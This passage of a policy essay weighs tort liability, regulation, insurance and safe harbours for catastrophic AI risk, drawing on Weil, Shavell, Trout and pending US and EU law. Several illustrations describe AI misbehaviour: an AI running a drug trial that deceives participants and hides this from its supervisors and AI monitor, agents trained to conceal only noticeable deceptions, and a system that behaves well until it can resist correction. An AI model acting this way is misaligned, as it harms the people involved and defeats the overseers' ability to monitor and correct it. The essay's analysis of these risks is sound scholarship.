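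Shavell (1986) also showed, in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, that negligence gives a company with limited assets a stronger incentive to take precautions than strict liability does. Under strict liability, a precaution only makes it less likely that the company will have to pay, whereas under negligence a company that takes due care owes nothing. If a court would treat the safeguard as due care, fitting it saves the developer the full $10 million of expected liability, and the developer would need only $3 billion in assets for it to be worthwhile. This counts against Weil's proposal of strict liability for AI. But negligence has this advantage only if the company knows in advance what a court will count as due care, and AI developers mostly don't.

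Limited assets can also lead a company to release a product that should not be sold. Suppose this one would earn $40 million but cost society $80 million, even with the safeguard. The company releases it anyway because it expects to pay at most $10 million for the harm. Shavell's own example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

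### What a regulator could require, and get wrong

An agency could make the safeguard a condition of selling the product. The company would then have to fit the safeguard even if it had too few assets to pay for an accident or was unlikely to be sued for one.

The agency does need a reasonable estimate of the harm. The safeguard is worth $30 million only if an accident would cost more than $6 billion. If officials put the harm at $4 billion when it is really $10 billion, they won't require the safeguard, and society loses a net $20 million. If they put it at $10 billion when it is really $2 billion, the company spends $30 million to prevent $10 million of expected harm, again losing $20 million.

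In Shavell's model, the regulator knows only the average harm across an industry and sets one standard for everyone. If one developer's product could cause $2 billion of harm and another's $14 billion, the average is $8 billion, and the regulator requires the safeguard of both. The result is a net loss of $20 million from the first developer and a net gain of $40 million from the second. If each developer had only $1 billion, liability alone would not have led either to adopt the safeguard. Rules therefore do better than lawsuits when companies' assets are small relative to the harm, when victims rarely sue, or when companies are so alike that one standard suits them all.

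Estimates of the harm from an AI catastrophe might be wrong by a factor of a thousand. An agency could study each frontier developer's circumstances separately, since there are few of them, but that would not fix the estimates.

A safety rule also leaves the decision to release the product with the company. The developer of the $40 million product could comply by spending $30 million on the safeguard, expect $5 million of liability, and still come out $5 million ahead. To stop the release, an agency would need the power to refuse approval, as the FDA had with thalidomide.

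### Catastrophes that no company could pay for

The richest technology companies could pay for some very large computer failures. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, puts the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at about $10 billion. A pandemic can cost far more. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that an AI system might help someone spread a virus more destructive than COVID-19, and cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Meta would need eighty years of its 2025 revenue to pay that sum.

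A court might also award less than the harm caused. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for "enormous" losses because they consider full liability unfair or socially undesirable. In the worst case, as Weil recognises, the disaster would leave no working legal system to hear the claim. The threat of damages would then give even the richest company no reason to take care.

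Limited assets can also distort which risks a company works on. A developer worth $1 billion loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $1 trillion one. If both are equally likely and equally expensive to prevent, the developer has no financial reason to prioritize preventing the larger one. Its executives may want to avoid a catastrophe for reasons unrelated to tort law, such as their own survival.

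### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks when a smaller accident reveals them. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces participants and hides this from its human supervisors and the AI system monitoring it. The drug harms 100 participants, who each lose $100,000, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million.

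But the jury also finds that deploying such a deceptive system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would therefore award each participant $20 million in punitive damages. The developer would then pay for the risk before any catastrophe happened, while it still had the money and a court could still enforce the judgment.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil explains that developers should expect to pay roughly the cost of the harm they expect to cause. That aim may require even larger awards. If the 0.2 per cent is the risk of the whole deployment, and only one deployment in ten would produce a warning that ends in court, an expected payment of $2 billion would require a $20 billion award, which a developer might not be able to pay either.

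American law does not currently allow such awards. Punitive damages usually require proof of malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could rarely provide in AI cases. The award in the example is also 200 times the compensation, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards much above nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. Weil replies that his proposal follows the original economic purpose of punitive damages, which is to deter harm that compensation alone does not deter enough. State courts and legislatures could change the rules on malice, but not the constitutional limit. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that his prescriptions are "much more controversial" than his account of existing law.

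Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that the proposal would work even if courts allowed it. Juries would have to guess the risk, their guesses would vary widely, and developers might choose to spend on good lawyers rather than on safety. The Hugging Face break-in shows how wide the range could be. If a jury thought those agents had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster, the punitive damages would be $100 million. At one in 100, they would be $10 billion. No expert could confidently tell the jury which estimate was closer.

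Weil fairly replies that any policy on catastrophic risk depends on such an estimate, including a regulator's decision about how strict to be. A jury at least knows how the system failed. But a regulator can use a rough estimate to choose between a few precautions, while a jury has to turn it into a sum of money, so a hundredfold error does more damage in court.

Developers could also respond by suppressing the warnings. Suppose a company penalises its agents for small, visible deceptions until they stop. The agents may have become more honest, or they may only have learned to avoid deceptions that people notice. In the second case, the lawsuits would stop but the catastrophic risk would remain. Weil concedes that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms may not reduce large ones to the same degree. He would therefore give more weight to a small harm if the same precautions would also have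 made the catastrophe less likely, but the jury would then have to estimate that effect too.

The most serious objection is that a catastrophe may give no warning. Weil (2024) says in *The limits of liability* that his mechanism would not work for such risks. There would be no earlier case to punish if an AI system behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction, or if a terrorist's first successful use of a model was to make a pathogen. Weil sees no strong reason to think that warnings will be rare, and OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control in testing supports him to some extent, at least for current agents. But a private lawsuit also needs a plaintiff, and hardly any of those incidents are known to have injured someone who could sue.

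### Centrepiece or support

Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law should support regulation, both because of the problem of very large harms and because the threat of damages restrains a company only as far as it believes it might cause harm. If several developers could release equally dangerous models, the one that most underestimates the danger will probably release first, a pattern economists call the winner's curse. If that company believes the chance of the $10 billion accident is 0.01 per cent rather than 1 per cent, its expected liability falls from $10 million to $100,000. A rule that requires a safety test applies to the company whatever it believes.

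Weil argues that liability directly addresses the underlying problem, which is that developers keep most of the profits from AI while other people bear most of the risk. A carbon tax works for climate change because every tonne of carbon dioxide does roughly the same damage, but nobody can measure a unit of AI risk that way. He also argues that regulators can require only precautions that somebody has already invented. Nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe, so he wants developers to have a financial reason to keep looking. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil starts from the strict liability that already applies to people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts could conceivably add frontier AI to the list of such activities, but warn that courts rarely extend it.

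Weil also accepts several limits on what liability can do. Development could move to countries with weaker laws, and an American court may be unable to collect from a developer with no assets in the United States. Governments are often immune from suit, and their officials respond more to politics than to damages. A developer may be unable to protect its models from a hostile state's hackers, however much it spends. Some contributions to a disaster are too indirect for liability to reach. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese laboratories catch up, and OpenAI then rushed to release a dangerous system to stay ahead, no court would hold Meta liable. Weil wants direct regulation or subsidies to address some of these problems.

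Weil's remedy for the winner's curse is to require liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a system unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to provide enough capital. Weil calls this "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. It works much like a licence granted by an insurer instead of an official, so on the largest risks his position is closer to that of van der Merwe and colleagues than their papers' titles suggest. They still disagree about who can better tell a safe system from a dangerous one before its release, and if nobody can, insurers' prices and agencies' rules will be equally arbitrary.

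### When insurance reduces risk

A company that cannot pay for the harm it might cause has little reason to insure against it voluntarily. In the worked example, fully insuring against the $10 billion accident would cost about $100 million without the safeguard. An uninsured company's expected liability is only $10 million, because bankruptcy protects it from the rest.

A legislature could make this insurance compulsory. If the insurer can see whether the company has fitted the safeguard, it will charge $50 million if the company has and $100 million if it hasn't. The company then saves $50 million in premiums by spending $30 million on the safeguard, and society saves the same amount. The premium also makes it unprofitable to release the product that would earn only $40 million. Insurance can therefore correct both how much care the company takes and whether it releases the product, which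 a safety rule cannot do by itself.

The result reverses if the insurer cannot observe the company's precautions. The insurer charges $100 million whether or not the company fits the safeguard, so the company, now fully covered, loses even the small incentive it had when its own $1 billion was at risk. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that it may then be better to require companies to hold a minimum level of assets. But this rule shuts out smaller companies that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. In AI, it would favor the richest developers, and even they could not hold enough to pay for a pandemic.

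Insurers can observe some precautions more easily than others. Shavell notes that an insurer can easily check whether a utility has installed a safety device but may struggle to tell how well the utility trains its operators. Similarly, an AI insurer could test whether a model refuses to help design a pathogen, but would find it much harder to know whether managers would delay a profitable release after a bad test result.

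Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, think AI insurers will mostly fail to improve safety, because cyber insurers mostly failed to improve security. Companies hid many attacks, so insurers lacked data, and attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers relied on questionnaires that missed important details. They set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. After an unexpected surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. Some of the lawyers they supplied after an attack discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong, which reduced the risk of being sued but not the risk of another attack.

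Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, replies that cyber insurers have since improved, and now scan customers' systems continuously and require precautions such as a second login step. Trout adds that AI insurers can test a model cheaply before anything goes wrong, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. Trout also argues that even a crude premium based on a company's size would make rapid expansion more expensive. This last point is right, but such a premium would slow a careful developer as much as a careless one.

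In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tries to identify when insurers reduce harm overall. Companies must already be taking too little care, since otherwise insurance can only make them less careful. The insurer must also reduce risk more than its cover increases it, for example by inspecting customers, enforcing safety standards or paying for research. Trout finds these conditions most likely to be met for rare disasters that hurt people other than a company's customers, because companies face little market pressure to prevent them.

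Trout recommends an insurance mandate for frontier AI that covers only catastrophes and encourages developers to form one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which its customers own. Each developer would lose money if another had an accident, so it would have a reason to insist on its competitors' safety. The mandate would also forbid a developer to insure itself through its own subsidiary, as some very large companies do, because a subsidiary is a poor check on its parent.

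Ordinary insurers will probably not offer this cover on their own. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, they quickly limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and the government had to step in. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough insurance for their lawsuits, which involve far smaller harms than a catastrophe would.

Insurance also cannot replace liability, because a developer that owes nothing for an accident has nothing to insure. Comments posted by the Institute for Law & AI (2025) criticize a draft report by a California working group on frontier AI for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they impose. But Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that stricter liability could leave the people it protects worse off if their cost of insuring against injury rises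 by more than the extra safety is worth.

### The nuclear model

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the main American precedent for insuring against catastrophe. Large nuclear plants must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability at about that amount, and Congress would have to decide who pays for anything more. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, note that the cap does not limit the harm itself. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at about $190 billion, about twelve times the total available under the American scheme.

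Trout credits insurers with much of the nuclear industry's good safety record. They inspect plants and rate their safety, and serious incidents have fallen by more than 90%. But federal inspectors worked in the same plants, so the insurers' share of the improvement is unclear. The evidence that insurers judged the risk well is stronger. In the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be much closer than the latest government report's estimate of once in 20,000 years.

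The government also promised to cover some of the operators' losses, but the fee it charged for this was much cruder, since it was based on each plant's maximum power. An operator could lower the fee by building a smaller reactor but not by running it more safely.

Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a template for AI. He argues that a liability cap makes sense if the main aim is to compensate victims, but that it removes the developer's responsibility for the harms that matter most. He adds that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but not an AI model, so no reliable rules would make up for the weaker liability. This is a strong objection to the cap but a weaker one to the shared contributions, which give every operator a reason to worry about the others. The proposal on Oxford Law Blogs would keep that part by making frontier developers jointly liable for whatever a bankrupt competitor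 could not pay. Even so, five developers that could each pay $200 billion would together cover only a sixteenth of the estimated American cost of COVID-19.

Charging a developer for the risk beforehand is the only way to make it pay for harms it could never afford afterwards. Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure developers against AI disasters and collect a fee for each large training run. Experts would estimate the risk in regular surveys, with a scoring system that rewards honest answers, and the fees could pay for safety research. On Weil's figures, a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion disaster would mean a fee of $2 billion. This equals his punitive damages, but nobody would have to wait for a warning or win a lawsuit. Trout admits that the survey method needs more testing. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) questions whether it is fair for taxpayers to underwrite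 a private technology through this kind of public insurance. The government also could not compensate anyone for human extinction, so a fee for that risk would in effect be a tax.

### Acting before a harm that happens once

A private suit for damages begins after the injury, so it cannot be the faster check on a harm that happens only once. A family that sues over a dangerous chatbot may protect other families by getting the company to change its conduct, but after a large enough catastrophe there may be no company left to change or nobody left to protect.

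Liability can act earlier only if companies anticipate it. A developer must believe that it might cause the disaster, that someone would sue, and that it would still be solvent and within a court's reach. All of these become less likely as the harm grows. Weil proposes that legislatures set the rules in advance so that companies expect liability early. According to Harvard College (2026), his talk that February was to present a framework of strict liability, insurance that increases with capability, and punitive damages.

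Of these three, only insurance would affect a developer before it releases a model. An insurer could charge a premium or refuse coverage on the first day, whereas a federal case typically takes almost three years to reach trial. A plaintiff can also ask for an injunction before a disaster happens, as LASST and California have done against OpenAI, but only if the danger is already apparent. Shavell also mentions prison for the people who run a company, another threat that does not depend on the company's assets. But prosecution, too, usually comes after the harm, and it deters executives only if the courts would still be able to try them after the disaster.

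## Using lawsuits and regulation together

Most industries face both lawsuits and regulators. A car maker must meet federal safety standards before it sells a car, and an injured driver can still sue it after a crash. Economists see good reasons for this overlap, but its value depends on how the law combines the two systems. For AI, for instance, Congress now faces the questions of whether a company that follows every rule can still lose a lawsuit and whether a federal rule overrides stricter state ones.

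### Why the combination can do better

Shavell concluded that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone, because each makes up for the other's weaknesses. When companies also face lawsuits, a regulator can set a lower minimum standard, one whose cost is justified even for the safest companies. The threat of damages then pushes riskier companies to exceed the minimum, while the minimum still binds companies that victims would never sue or that could not pay. An unusually dangerous company that would not be sued or could not pay will still take too little care.

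Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson gave a second reason in 1990, which is that companies often don't know what a court will demand. Suppose a $20 million test would cut the expected harm from a model from $60 million to $20 million. Because courts are unpredictable, the developer estimates a 40 per cent chance of losing a negligence suit without the test and a 30 per cent chance with it. Skipping the test costs the developer $24 million in expected damages, while running it costs $26 million, including $6 million in expected damages. The developer therefore skips the test, even though it would prevent $40 million in expected harm. If a rule requires the test and courts treat any breach as negligence, skipping it costs $60 million in expected damages, even if the regulator never imposes a fine.

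Uncertainty can also make companies too careful. A developer may test far more than the risk justifies if a little more testing would greatly improve its chances in court. A minimum standard does not prevent this. The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a promise that a company that meets a certain standard will not be liable.

### Breaking the rules and following them

Many American courts treat breaking a safety statute as negligence in itself, an approach known as negligence per se. In 1920, for example, New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights required by statute was negligence. But the accident must be of the kind the rule was supposed to prevent. In an 1874 English case, the sea washed sheep overboard after a shipowner ignored an order to keep animals in pens. The sheep's owner lost because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading. California's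 SB 53 has a similar limit. It targets catastrophes, so a breach would probably not help a family whose son died after talking to a chatbot, but it might help the victims of a major cyberattack.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would put a version of this rule into federal law. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) would treat an AI system as a product and make its developer liable for careless design, poor warnings, broken promises about the product and, even if the developer took every care, unreasonably dangerous defects. A system that breaks an applicable safety rule would count as defective for the risks that rule addresses. This clause would have little effect at first, because Congress has set hardly any safety rules for AI.

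Following the rules usually helps a company in court but doesn't guarantee that it wins. The bill keeps that approach, as does federal car-safety law. That is one reason Brooke Melton's parents could sue General Motors without showing that it had broken a federal standard.

From 1996, Michigan gave drug companies a full defence against product-liability suits over FDA-approved drugs, with narrow exceptions for fraud and bribery. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, and in 2007 agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims. Michigan's law kept patients there from sharing in that money, and the state repealed the law in 2023. New Jersey and Ohio chose a partial defence, in which FDA approval generally protects a company from punitive damages unless the company withheld information from the agency. Patients in those states can still sue for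 compensation.

Shavell argued that neither breaching a regulation nor complying with it should settle whether a company is liable. If compliance ends liability, a company with unusual risks has no legal reason to do more than the rule requires. If every breach proves negligence, a company with unusually low risks has to take precautions that waste money. For frontier AI, the greater danger seems to be that companies will do too little, because any rule written now will miss some risks.

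### Who can sue, and who can stop them

A safety statute can also give private individuals a right to sue over a breach. The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 lets people sue in federal court if a company injured them by knowingly breaking a federal product-safety rule. Federal courts rarely recognise such a right unless the statute expressly grants it.

The AI LEAD Act would let individuals, classes, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue in federal court. The bill would also void contract terms that waive users' rights or rule out a forum or procedure, which probably includes many arbitration clauses and bans on class actions. Congress can override arbitration clauses, but states mostly cannot. If a developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the company that deployed its system could have to pay instead.

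The bill fits the Hugging Face break-in less well, because its strict-liability provision, like ordinary product liability, covers only systems that a developer has sold or distributed. In August, about ten months after its sponsors proposed it, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as only introduced. A House Democrat has since floated another draft to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

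Some laws give a public body control over private suits. A worker who accuses an employer of discrimination under the Civil Rights Act must first complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which can investigate, try to settle the dispute or, against a private employer, sue. If the commission has neither settled the dispute nor sued after 180 days, the worker can usually demand permission to sue.

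The False Claims Act gives the government more control. A whistleblower who accuses a company of defrauding the government files the complaint in secret, and the Justice Department has at least 60 days to decide whether to take over the case. The whistleblower usually gets 15 to 25 per cent of the money recovered if the department takes over, and 25 to 30 per cent if it doesn't. The department can also ask the court to dismiss a suit it thinks is harmful. A developer that lied about safety tests to win a federal contract could conceivably face such a case under current law.

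No American agency has this kind of control over injury suits against AI developers. The legal scholar Matthew Stephenson argued in 2005 that Congress should let agencies decide which of their rules private people can enforce. An AI agency with that power could allow suits over hidden test results and refuse suits over trivial paperwork violations. But it could also block a suit that would expose its own failures. Letting plaintiffs go ahead without permission after a deadline would limit that danger.

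### Preemption and the fight in Congress

Two Supreme Court rulings on medical devices suggest that preemption, which takes away the right to sue, is easier to defend when an expert agency has already checked the product. In 1996 the court let a suit over a pacemaker proceed because the device had reached the market by a quicker route that mainly compared it with older devices. In 2008 it barred a suit over a heart catheter that had burst, because the FDA had examined the device's safety in detail before approving it.

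No federal agency approves frontier models, but members of Congress have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on many of them, as AI Frontiers noted, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" while keeping some state powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A proposal from Senator Marsha Blackburn would create federal duties on catastrophic risk and preempt state rules on the same subject, according to a summary from her office.

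Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, then produced two narrower plans in the House. A June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) gave two examples of state laws it would override, a California law that makes developers summarise their training data and part of another on labelling AI-generated images.

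Their FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, directly targets SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), the act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers over audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. A new official in the Commerce Department would set federal minimum requirements instead. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first. Federal and state attorneys general would collect penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

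The bill keeps generally applicable laws, which presumably include negligence and public nuisance, so the current suits against OpenAI could continue. Plaintiffs might also benefit from the audit reports that large developers would have to publish. But the new official would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the minimum requirements. If state duties lapsed immediately, there could be six months or more with neither set of rules in force.

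Senators were also negotiating a bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Its effect on private suits depends on details the negotiators had not published. A coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the Senate to set a federal minimum and let states go further, as the AI LEAD Act would. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, so the state laws still stood.

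### The European design

The European Union has connected its safety rules to private claims more closely. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, with an exception for free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of private data. (Britain still uses a 1987 Act based on the EU's older directive.)

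Most European countries have nothing like American discovery. Under the directive, a claimant with enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect was likely, or that it was likely to have caused the harm. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

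Under the directive, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it met every standard. It escapes liability if the law required the feature that made the product defective. It can also usually argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers may rely heavily on that defence, since even experts cannot fully predict how a new model will behave.

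The presumption that applies when a product breaks safety rules will be less useful to people suing over AI until the EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027. Otherwise, the directive should have an effect fairly quickly. Developers replace their models every few months, whereas old cars stay on the road for years after a new law, so the new rules will soon cover most models in use.

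Only individuals can claim under the EU's Product Liability Directive, which leaves out a company like Hugging Face. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped because it covered fault-based claims, including those by businesses. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output. Tran sees both directives as recognition that people harmed by AI have trouble getting evidence. The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so businesses still have to rely on each country's ordinary law.

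### The dispute over safe harbours

Some American proposals would protect developers from private suits in return for meeting a standard. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would give immunity to developers of AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use for their clients. Its conditions include publishing information about how the tools work and fail. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have protected developers that complied with standards set by outside bodies.

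*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system of private regulators. The government would authorise several bodies, and developers could choose one to check that they met a high standard of care. In return, a developer could not face tort suits over its customers' misuse of a model. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, while competing bodies could try different methods. The bodies would oversee the whole company, because a legal definition of a frontier model soon goes out of date. For example, many definitions based on training compute missed the first "reasoning" models.

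Ball's safe harbour is narrower than general immunity. It would not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which involved no customer, or claims under consumer-protection statutes, which state attorneys general often use. It could block suits by victims of the Florida State University shooting or by victims of a stalker who used ChatGPT. The Raine case would depend on the definition of misuse, since OpenAI argues that Adam misused its product. If courts accepted that argument, the safe harbour could cover some of the most serious harm to users.

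The best argument for safe harbours is that they reward precautions before anyone gets hurt. With a lawsuit, a developer may learn what it should have done only after the model is obsolete. *America’s Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, from the free-market R Street Institute, argues that this uncertainty favours large companies, which can afford the lawyers. It criticises the AI LEAD Act for exposing developers to open-ended standards, and proposes that courts enforce standards industry has already developed. This is a fair criticism of the bill's general duties, but less so of its clause on breaches of specific rules.

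R Street Institute also credits Section 230 with much of the internet industry's growth. But the law's protection has outlasted the conditions Congress had in mind in 1996, before social media feeds existed. Families harmed by social media apps spent years arguing that the law did not bar their claims. Cigarette companies gained similar protection from the warning labels that Congress required in the 1960s. In both cases, the protection lasted while Congress did little about the newer danger.

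A safe harbour can also discourage developers from doing more than it requires. If a $5 million test brings full protection, the threat of damages gives a developer no reason to spend $20 million on a better one. Competition between private regulators could make this worse, because a body that depends on developers for business may be reluctant to fail them. Credit-rating agencies had this conflict of interest when they gave high ratings to risky mortgage securities before 2008. Ball's plan includes safeguards against private regulators lowering their standards to compete for business. The FRONTIER Act would also use licensed private assessors, but the largest developers would have to hire one and would get no protection from tort suits in return.

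Updating the standard helps only if it happens quickly. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against data-breach suits if they follow a recognised cybersecurity framework. When the framework changes, they have a year to comply with the new version, which is a long time in frontier AI.

### Which designs keep lawsuits fast

A design that helps a developer get an early answer may stop an injured person from getting one at all.

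| Design | Effect on injured people | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Breach proves negligence or a defect | Less to prove, though causation remains | Clear duties where the rules are specific |
| Compliance is only evidence | They can sue at once | Little certainty before trial |
| Compliance bars punitive damages | They can sue at once, for less money | A limit on the worst awards |
| Compliance is a full defence | They must first show a breach | A chance of early dismissal |
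| An agency screens suits | A wait, often of 60 to 180 days | Possibly fewer weak suits |
| Federal law replaces state safety rules but not tort law | They can sue, but cannot rely on the state rules | One set of safety rules |

The New Jersey and Ohio approach is probably the best compromise for AI. A developer that ran the required tests and reported the results honestly would be safe from punitive damages, while families could still sue it immediately and see its files. The protection should expire after about a year unless the regulator renews it, so that a slow regulator doesn't leave an outdated standard in force. The protection should never cover a danger that the developer knew about and hid.

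This would rule out Weil's punitive damages for near misses against any developer that complied. It could also make it harder for other victims to find a lawyer, since a lawyer may refuse a difficult case without a chance of punitive damages. A legislature could make up for that by requiring a developer that loses to pay the plaintiff's legal fees, as the AI LEAD Act would allow.
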